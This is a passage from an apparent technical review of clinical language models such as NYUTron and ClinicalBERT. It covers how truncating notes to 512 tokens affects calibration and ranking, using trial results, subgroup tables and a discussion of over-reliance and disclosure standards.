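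CURA improved the Brier score for every outcome while changing AUC by less than one point. The results for the other two models were similar. Two common alternatives, averaging several separately trained classifiers and averaging repeated runs with random parts of the model switched off, made little difference.

Even with CURA, ClinicalBERT's probabilities are poor. Giving every patient the average risk would produce a far better Brier score on all five outcomes, though it would be useless for ranking patients. This is probably because Wang and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare positive cases in training, which inflates probabilities much as balancing the training data does. They did not compare CURA with simple rescaling, which might remove much of this inflation with almost no extra computation.

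CURA may be more useful for deciding which patients a doctor should review. Wang and colleagues measured how often patients who had the outcome got both a predicted risk below 10% and an uncertainty score below 0.1. The uncertainty limit is stricter, since only a predicted risk below about 1.3% satisfies it. With BioGPT, CURA had the lowest rate of these falsely reassuring predictions for four of the five outcomes, and its advantage was largest for death within 7 and 30 days.

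CURA cannot recover missing text, because it relies on the model's representation of whatever part of the note the model receives. In the worked example, each patient's nearest neighbours would be other patients whose notes have the same kind of opening, and about 10% of them would return. The second addition would therefore pull all 1,000 predictions towards 10%, the value they already had.

Sharma and colleagues estimate a large language model's confidence by having it write invented case descriptions for each possible diagnosis, then measuring how similar each description is to the real case. Diagnoses whose descriptions match well get higher probabilities. The researchers tested the method on six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On published case reports covering seven conditions, these probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 92.3%, compared with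 76.0% for the models' ordinary probabilities.

The new method was also much more accurate, at 96% compared with about 50%, so the two AUCs describe different sets of errors. The researchers report that the AUC advantage remains when they control for accuracy. They also note that with plenty of labelled data, a fine-tuned encoder with recalibrated probabilities is a strong and cheaper choice. Asking the same model repeatedly does not solve the problem of missing text because, as they point out, a model can be consistently wrong when its input lacks evidence.

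### Errors by note length and patient group

No published study appears to have measured how the calibration of BioBERT or ClinicalBERT changes with note length, truncation or added typos. Jiang and colleagues come closest on length, as they report a calibration curve for NYUTron and plot its performance against note length. The claim that good average calibration can mask the effects of truncation therefore rests on reasoning like that in the worked example.

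Two other studies measured accuracy by length and found problems with very short notes. *Predicting Clinical Diagnosis from Patients Electronic Health Records Using BERT-based Neural Networks* (2020) tested models on Russian records of patients' symptoms and medical history. Results were most reliable when the text had at least 20 tokens, which was true of 72% of the visits. *Predicting the target specialty of referral notes to estimate per-specialty wait times* also found poor accuracy on notes with few tokens. Checks of accuracy by length should therefore include very short notes as well as truncated ones.

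Longer notes seem to belong to sicker patients, at least in one New York health system. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the pretrained NYUTron model to predict readmission, using 161,773 admission notes from four hospitals and a limit of 512 tokens. When they sorted the notes into four groups by content, one group was mainly elderly patients with many chronic conditions and long notes. Another had adult patients with detailed notes, so length is not simply a sign of illness.

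The next table shows their results by the burden of chronic disease, on notes from a later period than the training notes.

| Burden of chronic disease | Readmission rate | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.4% | 74.8% | 0.25 |
| Moderate | 20.3% | 66.9% | 0.22 |
| High | 27.1% | 61.4% | 0.20 |
| Severe | 33.0% | 58.1% | 0.19 |

The sickest patients had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but also the lowest AUC, so the model could barely rank them by risk. A hospital that checked only ECE would conclude that the model worked best for these patients. Their ECE of 0.19 was still high, since predicted probabilities differed from observed rates by 19 percentage points on average.

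Truncation may explain part of the low AUC, because a longer note loses more of its text. The sickest patients may also be harder to tell apart even from complete notes, since nearly all of them have several serious conditions. Rahman and colleagues did not compare truncated with whole notes, so we cannot tell from their data how much each factor contributes.

Calibration also differed between hospitals. The ECE was 0.21 and 0.22 at the two largest and 0.42 at the smallest, where the AUC was 51%, about the same as guessing. Fine-tuning on each hospital's own notes lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.22 at the smallest hospital, from 0.27 to 0.08 at the second smallest and from 0.21 to 0.12 at the largest, but did not change it at the second largest. At the second-smallest hospital, the AUC rose by less than two points, so fine-tuning there improved the probabilities much more than the ranking.

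A hospital can check calibration by note length on its own past records if it counts the tokens before truncation. Each length group needs enough patients who had the outcome. In the worked example, the readmission rate among the 300 longest notes has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, small enough to detect a gap of 8 points. For an outcome as rare as death within 7 days of discharge in the CURA data, 300 notes would include only two or three deaths, so the hospital would need many thousands of notes.

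## Hospital systems that rely on truncated notes

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on past records. The best-documented live system that truncates notes is NYUTron, NYU Langone's readmission model. Jiang and colleagues ran it on discharge notes for four months in 2022. It identified most of the patients who were later readmitted, although it could use at most about a third of the text. The researchers did not test what the rest would have added.

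### From signature to prediction

NYUTron has 109 million parameters and the same basic design as BERT. For pretraining, the researchers split long notes into 512-token pieces and discarded any shorter piece left at the end, so a 1,500-token note supplied two pieces and lost its last 476 tokens. For both fine-tuning and the live system, they kept only the first 512 tokens of each discharge note.

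The live system runs when a doctor signs a discharge summary. The record software sends the text to a server, which strips out formatting, converts the text to tokens, discards everything past the token limit and computes a probability of readmission. The server then stores the result and emails the doctor, who could easily assume that the prediction takes the whole note into account.

Saving computing time is a weak reason to truncate notes at inference. The server has two graphics cards and runs the model in about a millisecond or less, so processing three or four pieces of each note would have added very little time. Training on longer input would take more computation.

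### How much text the model could use

Jiang and colleagues treat 400 words as roughly 512 tokens. That is more than the 300 words estimated earlier for BERT, probably because NYUTron's vocabulary comes from the hospital's own notes. The table uses their figure and average note lengths calculated from published word counts. The 2024 row uses totals from *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which include 97,586 newer notes added to the same collection. The last column is an upper limit, because a note under 400 words leaves part of the window empty.

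| Discharge notes | Number | Average words | Most text the model could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four hospitals, up to 2021 | 506,740 | 962 | 42% |
| Manhattan only | 296,519 | 855 | 47% |
| Brooklyn only | 113,275 | 1,260 | 32% |
| Live trial, early 2022 | 29,287 | 1,184 | 34% |
| 2024 | 97,586 | 1,235 | 32% |

The average note in 2024 was 28% longer than in the data up to 2021, so a fixed window covers a smaller share of the text. Jiang, Chen and colleagues found that NYUTron's AUC for readmission fell further on notes from 2024, after already falling on notes from late 2021. Truncation may have contributed, along with changes in patients and medical practice.

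Note length also differs between hospitals. In NYU Langone Health's *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System*, Eric Oermann, who supervised the project, says the model performed worse in Brooklyn than in Manhattan because the patients differ. Brooklyn's notes are also 47% longer, so the model processed a smaller share of each one. Local fine-tuning made up for the drop in performance, but it cannot restore text lost to truncation.

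### The 2022 trial

Between January and April 2022, the system processed notes from 29,286 discharges, and 3,271 of the patients (11.2%) returned within 30 days. The AUC was 78.7%. At a cut-off of 7% predicted risk, recall was 82.3% and precision was 20.6%. The counts below follow from the recall and precision, and all but the first column are approximate.

| | Returned | Did not return | Total |
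|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,692 | 10,390 | 13,080 |
| Not flagged | 579 | 15,630 | 16,210 |

The cut-off is low because the researchers wanted to identify at least 80% of readmissions, a target they chose for clinical reasons. They tested cut-offs one percentage point apart on validation data and describe 7% as the lowest that met the target. Recall rises as the cut-off falls, so they presumably mean the highest. A 7% cut-off makes sense if missing a readmission is about 13 times as bad as a false alarm, because at that risk, 93 patients are not readmitted for every seven who are.

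The model flagged 45% of all discharges, or about 109 patients a day. Of the flagged patients, 20.6% returned, compared with 3.6% of the others, so the flags were informative. But if a nurse spent 15 minutes phoning each flagged patient, the calls would take about 3,270 hours over the four months, or 73 minutes for each patient who returned.

Jiang and colleagues suggest making follow-up calls to low-risk patients and taking care not to discharge high-risk patients too early. Taking such care would be impractical for nearly half of all patients, so a hospital would probably need a higher cut-off for it.

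But raising the cut-off would tend to keep the patients who least need a warning. Doctors reviewed 100 readmissions and judged 61 unplanned and 27 preventable. The average predicted risk was 82.1% for the planned readmissions and 31.9% for the unplanned. A planned return, such as a scheduled round of chemotherapy, is probably easy to predict from a discharge note, but staff already know about it.

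If 27% of all the readmissions the model identified were preventable, staff would have to act on about 18 flags to reach one preventable case. That estimate is rough because the paper's main text calls the sample random, while its methods section describes choosing the ten highest and ten lowest predicted risks in each of five departments.

Two comparisons suggest that the opening of a note is useful on its own. On the late-2021 notes, NYUTron's AUC was about five points higher than that of a model based on LACE, a standard readmission score that uses length of stay, urgency of admission, chronic illness and recent emergency visits. In the second comparison, six doctors predicted readmission from 20 discharge summaries, with no time limit. Of the 11 patients who returned, the median doctor identified half and NYUTron identified nine. Both wrongly flagged one of the nine patients who did not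 return, but nine patients are too few to measure the false-alarm rate. In the live trial, NYUTron used the same cut-off and flagged 40% of the patients who did not return.

The trial had a single arm and no intervention, so it measured how well the model predicted readmission, not whether patients benefited. It also had no version of the model that used whole notes, so we cannot tell how many of the 579 patients the model missed had a decisive finding in the text that was cut off. The system stored each note with its prediction, so the researchers could check whether these patients had longer notes and whether the later passages would have changed the result.

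### Note length and calibration in the NYU study

In one experiment, the NYUTron study tested how note length affects the model's readmission predictions. It took notes of at least 400 words from late 2021 and cut them to 100, 200, 300 or 400 words. Performance improved as the notes got longer, and the study concluded that a longer context window could improve it further.

The experiment tested only text that fits within the model's window, so it does not directly measure the value of the text that truncation removes. The curve could flatten after 400 words, as the ICD coding results did once the input covered most of each note. Part of the loss on very short inputs may also have occurred because the researchers had fine-tuned the model on longer ones.

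They also plotted calibration curves for the late-2021 notes and the live trial, and judged the model well calibrated overall without adjustment. Before plotting, they divided every predicted probability by the largest one. If the largest was 0.8, a predicted risk of 0.40 would appear as 0.50. The curves therefore don't directly describe the probabilities to which the 7% cut-off applied. The curves also combine long and short notes, so they could hide offsetting errors that truncation can cause.

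### NYUTron since the trial

Imaging Technology News reported in June 2023 that NYU Langone's hospitals were using the tool to predict readmission. According to Healthcare IT News' *NYU Langone Health LLM can predict hospital readmissions*, the next step was a clinical trial to test whether acting on the tool's predictions reduces readmissions. Jiang and colleagues had called for randomised trials as the ultimate test of their approach. No results from such a trial appear to have been published.

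The same group has since built Lang1, a family of generative models pretrained on 14.5 times as much clinical text. The 1-billion-parameter model has a 2,048-token window and the 7-billion-parameter model has a 4,096-token window, but the group truncated every fine-tuning note to 512 tokens to make the comparison with NYUTron fair.

In a later version of the Lang1 paper, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that Lang1's average AUC across five tasks was only slightly higher than NYUTron's, and that the 7-billion-parameter model added little. Since neither more pretraining text nor a larger model made much difference, longer input is a natural thing to try next.

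The 2026 version includes a full-length test, which found no significant difference in AUC. But the models in that test were not fine-tuned, and even the best scored only 60% to 71% on four of the five tasks, including readmission. A model that can barely predict readmission from any text is unlikely to show how much the later sections help, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuned models.

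A newer NYU tool handles long notes differently. Washington Square News (2026), a student newspaper, describes a system that predicts which patients will need a nursing facility after discharge. One AI model searches a doctor's note for seven factors, such as social support and cognitive status, and writes a short risk summary. NYUTron then makes its prediction from the summary, which should fit easily in its input window. In February 2026, the researchers expected to give providers across the health system access within two to three months.

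Summarising notes first could reduce the loss from truncation, but the summary may also omit important information. If the first model leaves out a patient's dementia, NYUTron cannot recover it. The published evaluation would not reliably detect such an error, because the nurses whose judgments were used for comparison relied on the same AI-written summaries. The reported accuracy of 88% therefore does not show how often the summaries miss something important. The tool also uses only one note, although the team plans to add all relevant notes from a patient's first 24 hours.

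### Other tools

Truncation does not always matter. In *Improving case duration accuracy of orthopedic surgery using bidirectional encoder representations*, Zhong, Yao and colleagues (2023) used ClinicalBERT to predict how long surgery for a broken wrist or forearm would take. They gave it the first 512 tokens of each patient's X-ray report and combined its output with data such as the patient's age and the surgeon. Wrist X-ray reports are usually short, so truncation probably removed little.

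The predicted time was within 15% of the actual time in 33 of 56 test cases, compared with 15 cases when the researchers used the average of the surgeon's last three such operations. The study covered 201 patients at one surgery centre and used only past records. Zhong and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The same design would be riskier for an operation whose difficulty depends on a long medical history.

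Operative notes are a clearer case against truncation. Tavabi, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic evaluation of common natural language processing techniques to codify clinical notes*, assigned billing codes to 44,002 operative notes from Boston Children's Hospital. They describe truncation as the most common way to fit long notes into BERT, but rejected it because the details that determine a code are spread across the note. They split each note into pieces, ran a clinical version of BERT on each piece without fine-tuning it, and gave the combined output to a separate classifier.

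This kept all the text, but a classifier that used weighted word counts still had an average AUC 11 points higher than BERT's across 100 codes. Tavabi and colleagues had tried fine-tuning BERT, but training failed for most codes because each was so rare.

The word-count model also exposed errors in the hospital's records. For one common knee operation, its prediction differed from the recorded code in 203 notes, and an independent reviewer found the recorded code wrong in 198 of them.

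Models that process coded events, such as diagnoses and test results, can have the same problem as models that process notes. Wornow, Bedi and colleagues report that most such models have windows of under 1,000 tokens, while a full patient record can exceed 10,000 events. In their tests, longer windows improved predictions.

There appears to be no review that counts how many clinical models truncate their input or how many papers report truncation. Tavabi and colleagues call truncation the most common solution, but that is an expert impression, not a measured rate.

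### Over-reliance, disclosure and harm

Jiang and colleagues warn that doctors and administrators could rely too heavily on NYUTron because it fits smoothly into their existing work. They recommend continuously monitoring how people use its predictions and having doctors supervise any intervention. They also expect that hospitals could fully automate many operational uses. Truncation makes full automation riskier, because no one would compare the prediction with the part of the note that was cut off.

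The most dangerous kind of over-reliance is probably false reassurance. A false alarm takes up staff time, but the doctor can often dismiss it after checking the patient's record, whereas a patient who isn't flagged gets no such check. If a serious complication appears only in the part of the note that was cut off, a doctor who treats the low score as a second opinion may give the complication less weight, although the model never processed it.

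Current standards address this problem only indirectly, and none of the provisions described here mentions truncation. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, researchers should describe how they prepared their data and how users should handle poor or missing input. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions, including specifications for the input data where appropriate. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

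A clinician can hardly review the basis for a prediction without knowing which part of the note the model used. Jiang's and Zhong's groups both state the 512-token limit in their papers, but a doctor who receives a risk score is unlikely to have read them. A label next to the score, such as "based on the first 512 of 1,500 tokens", would be more useful.

No published report appears to link an injury or death to truncated input. This is weak evidence of safety, because hospitals would have trouble recognising such a case. When a model fails to predict a readmission, the error looks the same whether the model misclassified the relevant text or never received it. An investigator would need the original note, the token count and the stored prediction to tell the two apart.
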